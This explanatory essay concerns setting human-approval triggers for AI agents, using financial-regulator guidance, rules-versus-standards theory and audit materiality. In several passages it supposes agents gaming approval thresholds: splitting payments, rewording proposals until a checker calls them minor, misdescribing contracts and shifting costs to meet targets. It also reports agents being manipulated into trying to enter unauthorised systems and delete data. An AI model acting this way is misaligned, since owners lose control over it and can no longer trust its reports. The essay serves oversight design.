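# Deciding which decisions need human approval in organisations staffed by AI

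## What a human-approval rule is and what it must settle

A human-approval rule forbids certain actions in an organisation until a named person consents to them. Such rules are much older than computers. Companies limit what a manager may sign for, and many charities require two signatures on a cheque. The rules have come up again in AI governance because software can now do much of the work that people used to do within those limits.

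An AI agent is software that takes actions through tools, such as paying an invoice, sending an email, ordering stock or deleting a file. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. A language model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. A layer of ordinary software, the harness, turns the model's output into actions. The harness can also enforce an approval rule. When the model's output calls for a payment that the rule covers, the harness holds the payment and sends a person a request for approval.

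An AI-staffed organisation is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI agents make most of the day-to-day decisions. Few such organisations probably exist yet. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported that 52% of respondents to a Cambridge survey of the financial sector were actively adopting agents, and more than half of those were still at the pilot stage.

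### How an organisation run by agents could drift

People who own a firm or vote for a government mostly do not run it. They depend on staff who roughly understand what the organisation is for and sometimes object, such as when a clerk queries an odd invoice or an engineer refuses to sign off a drawing. Most of these checks are not written down, and an organisation can lose them without noticing when AI agents take over the staff's work.

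That leaves the goal as someone wrote it down. If the owners of a wholesaler instruct its agents to raise the profit margin, the agents might drop the backup suppliers and start paying small suppliers a month late. Both steps raise the margin, but the owners might have refused both if asked. Agents at a benefits agency, given a target for processing time, could reject incomplete applications that a caseworker would have completed over the phone.

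This is mostly a forecast, but regulators take its premise seriously. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, issued final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the FSB told firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Speed makes this worse. Reid and colleagues cite the finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail, and they add that an early error in a long plan compounds over every later step.

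Reserving some decisions for people lets someone who knows what the organisation is for stop an action before it happens. This is a partial remedy, since an organisation can also drift from its purpose through thousands of small actions, none large enough to need a person's approval. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the consultation draft that preceded the final guidance, also lists a "kill switch" that halts a system, periodic intervention by a person monitoring it, and a right of appeal for customers. Those controls mostly work while an agent is running or after it has acted, whereas approval comes before the action. The timing makes little difference for a badly worded email, but it is crucial when money is about to go to a fraudster. Approval is useful for actions that an organisation wants only in some cases, since it can block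 those it never wants by withholding the necessary tool from its agents.

### The five things to settle

A hypothetical distributor shows what writing such a rule involves. It has $200 million in revenue, $10 million in pre-tax profit and $120 million in assets. Its agents take 40,000 actions each working day, of which 200 are payments. Eight human officers can each spend four hours a day on reviews, and a proper review takes ten minutes, so the firm can review 192 decisions a day.

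The distributor cannot have people approve every action, so it has to choose which ones need approval. Approving everything would take about 6,700 hours of review a day, or some 1,670 officers. The 192 reviews that the distributor can manage cover fewer than one action in 200. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

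Say its owners write one line: payments above $10,000 need human approval. The line looks complete, and it leaves most of the work undone.

The rule has a trigger, the condition that makes approval mandatory. This trigger is a threshold, meaning the owners stated it as a number, but it covers only payments. An agent that signs a five-year warehouse lease pays nothing on the day of signing, so under the rule as written it doesn't need approval.

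The owners also have to define what counts as one decision. If a supplier sends three invoices of $4,000 for a single order, the harness processes three payments, each well under the limit, and the firm has spent $12,000. This can happen even if nobody meant to get round the rule.

The rule must also specify who can approve a decision. "A human" could mean the officer who gave the agent its task, or the one whose bonus depends on the sale. The FSB wrote in its draft that the people who oversee AI should have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", which rules out a junior employee who is able to approve requests but too afraid to refuse them. It also suggested dual authorisation for some transactions.

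The rule must also cover what happens when the approver doesn't respond, whether because they are ill, asleep or have 60 requests waiting. If a payment waits, the firm may pay a late fee or lose a shipment. If the payment goes ahead after 24 hours, the rule has become a notice period, because no person has consented, and whatever arrives on a Friday evening goes through unexamined. For payments, the natural default is to wait, with a named deputy taking over after a set time. Waiting is a poor default where delay causes the harm. An agent that detects contaminated food in the warehouse, for example, should probably be free to stop deliveries at once, and the owners have to write that exception in advance.

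Finally, someone has to check that the rule works. The queue of requests contains only the actions that the trigger caught, so the checker must sample actions that never reached a person as well as review the approvals. In its draft, the FSB recommended that firms investigate reviewers who consistently approve agents' recommendations without change, and that they have staff who did not design a deployed system monitor it. In its May 2026 edition, IMDA added measures of how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. A trigger can also become outdated. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB observed in its final guidance that agents' actions and capabilities change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A rule that once covered every way an agent could spend money may therefore miss new ones.

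### Missed decisions and needless referrals

A trigger can fail in two directions. A missed decision is a high-consequence decision that the trigger fails to send to a person. A needless referral is a decision that goes to a person although nothing important was at stake. (A "yes" does not make a referral needless. An officer who agrees to buy a $3 million warehouse has settled something important.)

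The distributor's payments show how reducing one of the two errors increases the other. The firm makes 200 payments a day and spends about $190 million a year, or roughly $760,000 per working day, so the average payment is about $3,800. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the day's payments exceed $10,000 and 90 exceed $2,000. Suppose also that ten payments in a month of 20 working days are high-consequence, perhaps because a fraudster has altered a supplier's bank details, and that six of these exceed $10,000, three are between $2,000 and $10,000, and one is below $2,000.

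| Payments that need approval | Referrals a month | High-consequence payments caught | Missed decisions | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10,000 | 400 | 6 | 4 | 394 |
| Above $2,000 | 1,800 | 9 | 1 | 1,791 |
| All | 4,000 | 10 | 0 | 3,990 |

Lowering the threshold from $10,000 to $2,000 catches three more bad payments but requires 1,400 more reviews, or about 233 hours. If an officer's hour costs $150 (again an invented figure), the firm spends about $35,000 to stop three payments that cannot total more than $30,000. On those numbers, it should keep the $10,000 threshold unless small payments can do damage far beyond their amounts. Some can, such as a $3,000 payment that tests a stolen account before a much larger one or goes to a company under sanctions. But the danger in those cases comes from something other than size, so lowering the threshold is a poor way to find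 it.

The owners face this trade-off only while the dollar threshold is the only thing they change. A better test can reduce both errors at once. If the rule also caught any payment to a bank account that the firm had never paid before, it might stop most of the altered-details frauds while adding a handful of referrals a day, and the owners could perhaps raise the dollar threshold to offset the extra referrals. Better tests take effort to write and data to apply, and the owners will eventually run out of them, after which a stricter rule will again mean more work for the people who approve payments.

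The table also overstates how well the strict settings work, because it assumes that a reviewer who receives a bad payment recognises it. The 4,000 referrals in its last row exceed the 3,840 that the officers can examine in a month, and people who must approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore digital ministry's launch statement for IMDA's framework, describes the related danger of automation bias, in which people over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past. Lowering the threshold past some point may therefore let more bad payments through, because reviewers approve them by mistake.

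### What official bodies ask for

In its June draft, the FSB came close to the distributor's one-line rule. For agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money, it listed "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value". It also suggested denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. More generally, it suggested approval checkpoints for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. It gave no figure for the transaction value and did not specify whether it applies to one payment or to the total paid to one recipient.

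The October guidance puts more weight on the trigger. CNA reports that, under the guidance, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek account of the final text, the intensity of oversight should depend on the materiality (roughly, the importance) and risk of each use, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. Institutions are to define the specific conditions themselves.

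Those five criteria, which were already in the draft, are of limited help with the distributor's problem because they apply to a use of AI as a whole. Paying suppliers is one use, but it includes 200 payments a day with very different consequences. Autonomy, complexity and explainability are also properties of the system, so they can justify a stricter trigger for an opaque agent than for a transparent one, but they cannot distinguish between payments made by the same agent.

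The FSB also dropped a draft recommendation to adapt human-resources controls so as to treat agents as "synthetic employees", CNA reports. The change removes a shortcut for anyone writing an approval rule, which was to give the agent the signing limit of the clerk it replaced. That limit was tolerable partly because the clerk worked at human speed and noticed when something looked odd. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) also describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer found, during testing, that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. An agent that can be manipulated this way is a poor judge of when to refer a decision to a human.

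Singapore's framework starts from "significant checkpoints", for which IMDA gives high-stakes or irreversible actions as examples. The May 2026 edition, which IMDA updated in June, also sets out four levels of human involvement. At the closest level a person approves every action, and at the loosest a person only observes and may audit the agent's actions afterwards. The two middle levels differ in which steps they treat as significant enough to need approval. Where agent and human "collaborate", the agent needs approval before steps such as writing to a database or making a payment. Where the agent operates and the human approves, a person has to consent only when something has failed or the step is critical, such as deleting a database or making a payment larger than "a predefined amount". At the distributor, the collaborative level would send all 200 daily payments for approval, which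 is more than the officers can review even without the database entries. The looser of these two levels is feasible, but which payments need approval then depends on an amount that the firm chooses for itself.

None of this requires a firm to adopt a particular number. The FSB's twelve practices are voluntary, and institutions can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risk, as DIGIT notes. The FCA likewise rejects a "one-size-fits-all" approach and leaves firms to respond in proportion to each use, its risks and its potential impact, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

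The phrase "above a certain value" gives no figure because any universal figure would be wrong for nearly everyone. A payment of $10,000 is trivial to an international bank and more than twice the distributor's average. But without a figure, the phrase excludes very little. The distributor could set the value at $1 and overwhelm its officers with requests, or at $5 million, half a year's profit, and perhaps never need their approval. Both choices would fit the phrase, though a supervisor might well object to the second on the ground that oversight should be effective.

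## Choosing between fixed rules and general standards

The distributor's owners could write their trigger for human approval in three ways. "Payments of $10,000 or more" is a bright-line rule, which the owners define in advance and the harness applies without judgement. "Decisions of major consequence" is a standard, so someone has to decide what it covers in each case. A list of named acts, such as signing a lease, opening a bank account or deleting a backup, is also a bright-line rule, but it sorts actions by kind, regardless of size.

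A list of acts that need approval is quick to write, but it only works if the harness can detect those acts. Deleting a backup usually requires one particular tool, so the harness can hold every call to that tool for approval. But an agent can agree to a lease by replying "we accept" to an email, and the harness registers only that an email was sent. "Entering a new line of business" is even harder to detect because no single action amounts to it, so owners who list it have in effect written a standard.

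### What each form costs

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by when the law's content is decided: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides after a crash what counted as excessive. Rules take more work to write, because lawmakers have to find the right limit, but standards take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what a court would decide and courts have to decide it.

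The choice therefore depends heavily on how often people will use the law. A rule is the better choice when

N × s > D + E

where N is the number of uses, s is what the rule saves on each use, D is the extra cost of drafting it, and E is the extra cost of its mistakes. (E counts only the mistakes beyond those that people would make in applying the standard, since they misjudge cases too.)

Sorting the distributor's 40,000 daily actions into major and minor would take people 333 hours a day at thirty seconds each, and the officers have only 32 hours a day. At $150 an hour, the sorting would cost $50,000 a day, or $12.5 million over a year of 250 working days, which is more than the firm's profit. The harness can compare a number with a limit for almost nothing. Suppose a good set of rules takes 400 hours to write, at a cost of $60,000. The rules would still be the better choice unless their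 mistakes cost over $12.4 million a year more than the officers' mistakes would.

The result is much closer for the payments alone. An officer could sort 200 of them in 100 minutes a day, for about $62,500 a year. In the earlier example, the $10,000 threshold missed four bad payments a month, worth up to $32,000 in total, or $400,000 a year. If the officer caught a quarter of these by looking at each payment for thirty seconds, the sorting could pay for itself. The officer might well catch fewer, since a payment to a fraudster's account looks like any other until someone rings the supplier.

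Kaplow also distinguished the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be, since a rule can have twenty exceptions and a standard can depend on a single factor. This matters for the distributor because many objections to rules apply only to simple ones.

### Errors on both sides of the line

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that rules produce mistakes because they rest on generalisations that stand in for their purposes. A restaurant might ban dogs to spare its customers a nuisance. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a quiet dog that would bother nobody, and under-inclusive because it lets in a man with a loud radio.

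The $10,000 threshold is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It sends the distributor's $14,000 electricity bill to an officer every month, although the amount barely changes and the money always goes to the same account. But it lets the agent pay $6,500 to settle a customer's complaint without approval, even if the agent has admitted in the settlement that a product sold to thousands of other customers is defective. In the earlier example, over-inclusion caused the 394 needless referrals a month and under-inclusion caused the four missed decisions.

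Exceptions can reduce these errors. For example, the owners could exempt any recurring bill that is within 10% of the previous month's. But each exception takes time to draft and may create a loophole. A supplier who learned of this one could raise its bill by 9% a month and nearly triple it within a year.

Schauer also points out that having a rule means following it even where it fits badly. Suppose the distributor lets its agents skip approval whenever a payment above $10,000 is plainly harmless. The agents would then decide every case by whether it is harmless, and the $10,000 threshold would no longer have any effect. The 394 needless referrals take about 66 hours of review a month, and any rule involves some wasted effort of this kind.

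### Answering before the act

In ordinary law, standards take little work to administer, partly because courts never have to apply them to most conduct. Millions of drivers get home without a judge deciding whether their speed was excessive. An approval rule, however, must be applied to every action. The harness has to determine whether a payment needs consent before the money is sent, so a person or system must decide each case in advance and cannot rely on a court or auditor to interpret the rule afterwards.

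This also weakens the usual argument for leaving rare matters to a standard. The distributor might buy another company once in ten years. Defining "acquisition" precisely, with its share purchases, asset purchases and options, could take 40 hours of drafting, for a decision that any officer would recognise in a minute. On Kaplow's reasoning, the owners should skip the drafting and rely on a standard. But the officer would first have to find the decision among that day's 40,000 other actions. The N in the formula is the number of actions that someone has to check, which can be enormous even if the decision they are looking for is very rare.

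A rule can reduce that number. Suppose the distributor's agents can sign contracts only through one tool, which they use 12 times a day. If the harness holds every signature for approval, the officers can read all 12 contracts in two hours and judge them by a standard as vague as the owners like. The owners would also have to make sure that agents can't commit the firm by emailing "we accept", perhaps by telling suppliers in writing that no email binds the firm.

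Courts also have earlier decisions to guide them, which make a standard more definite over time. The distributor would start with none, so in the first year its officers would mostly be guessing. They could record why they treated a certain supply contract as major and expect the next officer to follow the same reasoning. After a few years the firm would have something close to a rule, based on real cases.

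### Why a fixed rule may need a standard behind it

A fixed rule has an exact threshold that people can stay just below, while a general standard does not. If orders of $10,000 or more need approval and approvals slow an agent down, an agent trained to finish quickly may come to favour $9,900 orders, even if nobody intended to evade the rule.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. With 3% inflation, $10,000 will buy in ten years what about $7,400 buys now, so the threshold becomes stricter without anyone deciding that it should. New tools, by contrast, can weaken it. If the distributor's agents gain the power to issue credit notes, which reduce what a customer owes, an agent can give away $50,000 without making a payment. A general standard requiring approval for "decisions of major consequence" would cover that credit note from the first day.

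A standard's vagueness may also help keep people complying when enforcement is weak. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) considers states that leave some laws unenforced because enforcement is costly. When a state doesn't enforce a rule, people get a fairly clear signal of how little it can do and can break the rule to some extent without being punished. An unenforced standard gives them a less clear signal, so they may go on complying. Something similar could happen at the distributor if tired officers approved everything below $15,000 unread. With a fixed rule, a manager who studied the logs would learn that the real limit was $15,000, but a standard would leave him less sure. However, the argument relies on people fearing punishment, whereas a harness that holds every covered payment works without that fear.

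In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the tax scholar David Weisbach argued for combining rules with standards. Drafters write tax rules with common transactions in mind and get some of the uncommon ones wrong. These errors matter because taxpayers choose their transactions. Once an adviser finds an odd arrangement that the rules tax too lightly, other taxpayers copy it, and the government has to write another rule with gaps of its own. A general standard against abuse lets officials strike down such arrangements without writing a new rule for each. The rules can then stay simple, because drafters no longer have to foresee every arrangement.

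In 1995 the US Treasury added a general anti-abuse regulation to the detailed tax rules for partnerships. In 2010 Congress wrote into statute a test that courts had developed. Under that test, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The statute lets the courts decide when the test is relevant.

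For the distributor, the combination could read: "Payments of $10,000 or more need approval. So does any other action that would have the same effect as such a payment while avoiding approval." The second sentence covers the $50,000 credit note, even if nobody had thought of credit notes when writing it. This standard should only add approvals, never remove them, so that no agent can argue that a $14,000 payment is a minor matter. Anti-abuse tests generally work in one direction like this. For example, the American tax authorities can argue that a transaction was really something other than its form suggests, but taxpayers normally can't argue this about a form they chose themselves.

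Tax law also shows the drawbacks of such a standard. In *The substantive canons of tax law*, Choi observes that courts have traditionally framed anti-abuse doctrines as tests that weigh many facts about the taxpayer's case but ignore the tax statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which causes inconsistency and confusion. Choi proposes that courts treat the doctrines as presumptions that a statute's text or purpose could rebut. *Corporate Shams*, an empirical study in the New York University Law Review, gives more reason for optimism. It finds that more than a century of court opinions, taken together, show where legal planning shades into abuse. The distributor has no such body of opinions, so its officers are likely to be at least as inconsistent as the judges Choi describes unless the owners write down the purpose of the approval rule and some worked examples. But the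 easier a standard's results are to predict, the more it resembles a fixed line, and *Corporate Shams* offers its findings to corporate attorneys as well as to the government.

An anti-abuse test influences taxpayers even if officials seldom use it, because a taxpayer who loses under it owes the tax and often a penalty. The distributor can't influence an AI agent this way, because the agent has no money to lose. The firm can penalise the manager who set the agent up, rewrite the agent's instructions or take away a tool. Those steps may prevent a repetition, but they won't bring back a payment. The distributor should therefore apply its standard before the agent acts wherever practical, but it still has to work out who or what could do that 40,000 times a day.

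### Using a model to apply the standard

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argued that technology would make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". They call these commands micro-directives. A driver, for example, might receive the right speed for that road in that weather instead of a speed limit or a warning against excessive speed. *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, an essay in Law & Liberty, makes a narrower prediction. People can't be sure how courts will apply standards, but this disadvantage should shrink as computers get better at predicting what courts will do.

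Language models make the idea affordable for the distributor. Suppose it costs one cent for a model to read an action and judge whether it is of major consequence. Judging ten million actions a year would cost $100,000, compared with $12.5 million if people did it. A set of rules that costs $60,000 to draft would then save only $40,000 in its first year, and its mistakes could easily cost more than that. So Casey and Niblett are right about a large part of the problem, since the strongest economic argument for rules depends on judgement being expensive.

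It is harder to know whether the model's answers are right. A model that predicts court decisions can learn from past decisions and be checked against later ones, but the distributor's officers have never ruled on most of the cases their model would face. They could label 500 past actions as major or minor, at ten minutes each, and test the model against the labels. That would take 83 hours and cost about $12,500. But the officers would then be deciding much of the standard's content before any agent acts, which makes it more like a rule by Kaplow's definition. A micro-directive is arguably a very detailed rule that nobody can read from end to end. The owners save money by not having to draft it, but they have to spend some of the savings on labelling and testing.

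The firm would also have to test the model for consistency, which a numerical threshold provides automatically. It could describe the same lease in three different ways, or resubmit the lease after the developer updates the model, and count how often the answer changes. If the model wrongly flagged even 1% of the 40,000 daily actions, it would create 400 needless referrals a day, about twice what the officers can review.

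Instant answers also bring back the problem of people staying just below the threshold for approval. An agent that can consult the model before acting can reword its proposal until the model classifies it as minor. A court's vagueness offers some protection against this because nobody can rapidly test draft after draft of a transaction on a judge. The distributor could prevent its agents from querying the model and limit resubmissions, but the agents would still learn something from each refusal.

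### When the agent interprets its own limits

Casey and Niblett's machine interprets standards on the lawmaker's behalf. In an AI-staffed organisation, the easiest interpreter of "major consequence" to use is the agent about to act, because it already knows the task, but this is also the agent that the standard should restrain. Suppose a purchasing agent has to sign 20 suppliers by Friday, and one of them wants an exclusive five-year deal. If the agent calls the deal major, it will probably miss its target. It may wrongly decide that the deal isn't major because it sincerely sees the deal as part of its task.

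Schauer treated rules partly as a way of allocating power. A rule limits what the person applying it may consider, which leaves more of the decision to whoever wrote it. This reason for fixed rules does not depend on the cost of judgement, so cheaper models do not weaken it.

Having a separate model apply the standard removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But that model may still depend on the acting agent's account, and the agent could describe the exclusive deal as a "routine update of supplier terms", so the separate model should read the contract itself. Even then, two models from the same developer may miss the same problems.

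The amount and the bank account in a payment order are much harder to misdescribe than the payment's purpose, because the bank acts on them. If the agent enters $9,000, only $9,000 leaves the firm, but the agent can write any purpose it likes without affecting the payment. The distributor's owners could therefore have the harness apply the threshold and the list to facts such as the amount and the account. A separate model could apply the standard to the original documents and send doubtful cases to an officer. The acting agent could ask for approval at any time but could never waive it.

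This arrangement depends heavily on the threshold, but the owners have not yet explained why they chose $10,000. Accountants have long had to defend such numbers, and their test of materiality combines a percentage with judgement.

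## Setting a size threshold: materiality in accounting and securities law

In accounting and securities law, something is material if it is large or important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. Auditors turn this test into a dollar figure for every company they examine, so their method is a natural starting point for setting a human approval threshold.

### How important a fact must be

American law forbids companies to leave material facts out of the statements they send shareholders before a vote. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the US Supreme Court had to decide how important a fact must be to count as material. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five nominees on its ten-member board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of TSC's assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the companies had not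 mentioned, among other things, that National's president chaired TSC's board.

A lower court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers who feared lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote, even if the fact wouldn't have changed the vote. In other words, the fact has to significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. TSC's shareholders already knew about the 34% stake and the five directors, so the Court would not declare the chairmanship material without a trial.

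Needless referrals would overwhelm officers much as the avalanche would overwhelm shareholders. If the invented distributor's agents referred everything an officer might consider important, they would refer a large part of their 40,000 daily actions. The "total mix" is a useful idea for approvals too. An officer who has seen the same supplier's invoice every month for three years learns little from the next one, but a lot from learning that the supplier's bank account has changed.

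### Probability times magnitude

Many decisions matter because of an event that may never happen. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied merger talks three times before agreeing to merge, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The company argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree in principle on price and structure. The US Supreme Court rejected this rule and adopted a test from an earlier case, which balances the probability of an event against its magnitude for the company. For example, board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers are evidence of probability, and the size of the two companies helps to show magnitude.

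The Court spoke of balancing and gave no formula, but the obvious way to balance the two is to multiply them:

expected loss = probability of the loss × size of the loss

Suppose one of the distributor's agents is about to sign a supply contract that carries a 10% chance of an $8 million compensation claim, an expected cost of $800,000. Another agent wants to replace the firm's forklift trucks for $300,000. The contract is the bigger decision by expected cost. But because the firm pays nothing when it signs, a threshold based on payments would require human approval for the forklifts and not for the contract.

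An approval rule based on expected loss has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to estimate the probability. If the agent puts the chance of a claim at 3%, the expected loss falls to $240,000 and the contract ranks below the forklifts. Nobody could show from a single contract that 3% was wrong, and an agent with a deadline has a reason to favour the low estimate. Second, multiplying the loss by its probability can make a disaster look minor. Most owners would want to hear about a 0.2% chance of losing all $120 million of the firm's assets, but the expected loss is again only $240,000.

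The distributor could deal with both by adding a limit on the worst case. For example, any contract that could cost more than $2 million would need approval, however unlikely the loss. Contracts often state a maximum liability, which a harness or a separate model can read without relying on the agent's estimate. The owners should treat a contract that states no maximum as exceeding the limit.

### How auditors arrive at a number

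An auditor can't check every entry in a company's books, so when planning the audit, they decide how large an error would have to be to influence people who rely on the accounts. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes the usual method in *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), the British edition of an international standard. The auditor picks a benchmark, such as profit or revenue, and takes a percentage of it. As examples, the FRC gives 5% of pre-tax profit for a for-profit manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a non-profit body, but the auditor may go higher or lower. PastPaperHero, a training site for accountancy exams, also uses 0.5% of revenue and 1% of total assets in a worked example.

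These percentages give very different results when applied to the distributor. The last column shows a bad year in which pre-tax profit falls to $100,000 while revenue and assets stay the same.

| Benchmark | Normal year | Year of near-zero profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of pre-tax profit | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.5% of revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1% of total assets | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
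| 1% of revenue | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

Even in the normal year, the highest figure is four times the lowest. PastPaperHero recommends the lowest as the prudent choice. Some auditors instead average three or four benchmarks, according to CPA Ireland's *Materiality and its practicalities*. Averaging the first three rows gives $900,000 in the normal year and $735,000 in the bad one, a fall of only about 18% even though the profit has gone.

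The 5% figure has the opposite problem in the bad year, when it shrinks to a hundredth of its former size although the firm buys and sells as much as before. If the distributor makes a loss, the formula gives no usable figure. The FRC suggests using gross profit or revenue as the benchmark when profit is volatile, or a "normalized" profit based on past results when something exceptional has happened. If the distributor uses last year's $10 million as its normal profit, the threshold returns to $500,000. But an error of $150,000 would then fall below the threshold even if it turned a $50,000 loss into a reported profit of $100,000.

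The auditor next sets a lower working figure, which the FRC calls performance materiality. This leaves room for individually small errors and for errors the auditor never finds. Three undetected errors of $200,000 in the same direction would together exceed the distributor's $500,000 threshold. The FRC gives no fixed percentage, but if the auditor chose 70% of the threshold, the working figure would be $350,000.

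American auditors of listed companies follow the same two steps under *AS 2105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. They must express materiality as a specific amount and set a lower "tolerable misstatement" for individual accounts. They must also set a separate, lower materiality level for any account where a smaller error would influence investors, such as dealings with a company that a director owns. The distributor could do the same, with a general threshold of $10,000 and a threshold of zero for payments to its directors, officers and their relatives.

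### Why 5% is only a first step

*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, considers a company that overstated its net income by 4%. Its managers and auditor called the error immaterial because no item was wrong by more than 5%. The staff disagreed and wrote that exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They accepted 5% as an initial step for making a preliminary assumption that a smaller error is immaterial, but said the company and its auditor must then consider the circumstances.

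The staff listed facts that can make a small error material, including that it turns a loss into a profit or hides a breach of a loan agreement. If the distributor lost $40,000 in a bad year, an overstatement of $60,000 would let it report a profit of $20,000, although $60,000 is only 0.03% of revenue. If its bank can demand early repayment when annual profit falls below $9.8 million, a $250,000 error that lifts profit from $9.75 million to $10 million could conceal a threat to the firm's survival, although the error is only half the 5% figure.

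The same list includes errors that hide a change in a trend, a failure to meet analysts' forecasts or an unlawful transaction, and errors that affect compliance with regulations or increase managers' pay. It also matters whether the error concerns a part of the business that managers have described as important, and how precisely the item can be measured, since a $50,000 mistake is harder to excuse in a bank balance than in the estimated cost of a lawsuit.

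Some of these facts could become triggers. The harness could recalculate the loan ratios before a large purchase and hold the purchase if it would bring the firm close to a breach. It could also hold any change to the figures that determine a manager's bonus. But a payment order has no field showing that the payment conceals an unlawful transaction, so a person or a separate model would still need to read the documents to check for that.

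SEC staff also warned against assuming that small deliberate errors are harmless, since managers who falsify earnings presumably expect the change to matter to investors. An AI agent might make similar errors without planning to falsify anything. If the owners tell the accounting agent to keep monthly profit above $800,000, it may learn to record $30,000 of December's costs in January. Each error would look trivial on its own, so a checker should see whether nearly all of them move profit towards the target.

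Misstatements can also be material when they cancel each other out. The staff gave the example of a company that materially overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount. Its profit is correct, but its accounts are still misleading. By the same reasoning, one of the distributor's agents shouldn't be able to combine a $600,000 purchase with a $595,000 sale and report a single decision worth $5,000.

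### The case against a bright line

The Supreme Court rejected another fixed threshold in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). According to Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*, Matrixx's Zicam nasal sprays brought in 70% of its product revenue, and the company did not disclose reports that the sprays had caused people to lose their sense of smell. When shareholders sued, Matrixx argued that such reports were material only if they were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone was unlikely to explain them.

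All nine justices rejected statistical significance as the threshold for materiality (SCOTUSblog, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*). According to Summers and Newman (2016), *'Matrixx,' Materiality and Statistical Significance*, the Court acknowledged that a fixed line is clear but thought the danger of including too much or too little outweighed that clarity. The proposed line would have excluded reports that are not statistically significant, which regulators and medical researchers often act on.

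The decision also makes sense in terms of probability and magnitude, because even a modest chance of losing the product that brings in 70% of revenue is serious. If five of the distributor's customers report that their heaters have started to smoke, an agent that waits for statistical significance before telling anyone could ship thousands more heaters.

The harness can still use a numerical threshold for approvals despite these cases, because it has to sort every action in advance, whereas a court judges one dispute afterwards. Auditors face a milder version of this problem. Both the FRC and the PCAOB accept that it isn't practical to design audit procedures to look for errors that matter only because of their nature. Auditors therefore search largely by size, then judge what they find by both size and nature. A trigger for human approval is also a way of searching, so it needs numbers and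 lists, even though the officer who receives the request should not judge it by its amount alone.

### Errors that build up over years

Small errors can also add up over several years. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes a company that overstated a liability by $20 a year for five years. Each year it compared only the new $20 with its threshold and concluded that the error was immaterial. By the fifth year, its balance sheet overstated the liability by $100.

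The company's method, which accountants call the rollover approach, counts only the error that arises in the current year. The "iron curtain" approach counts all the error in the year-end balance sheet, whenever it arose. Suppose the distributor's agents fail to write off $150,000 of damaged stock each year. The error stays at $150,000 under the rollover approach, below the $500,000 threshold, but reaches $600,000 in the fourth year under the iron curtain approach.

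The iron curtain approach also misses some errors. If the distributor writes off the full $600,000 in the fourth year, $450,000 of costs from earlier years are deducted from that year's profit, but the approach does not count this as an error. SEC staff therefore told companies to measure every error both ways and to correct the accounts if either result is material.

An approval rule needs a similar double check. An agent could raise a customer's credit limit by $8,000 a month without ever crossing a $10,000 threshold, and after a year the customer could owe an extra $96,000. The harness should compare the threshold with both the latest increase and the total increase since an officer last approved the limit.

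### Whether companies exploit the thresholds

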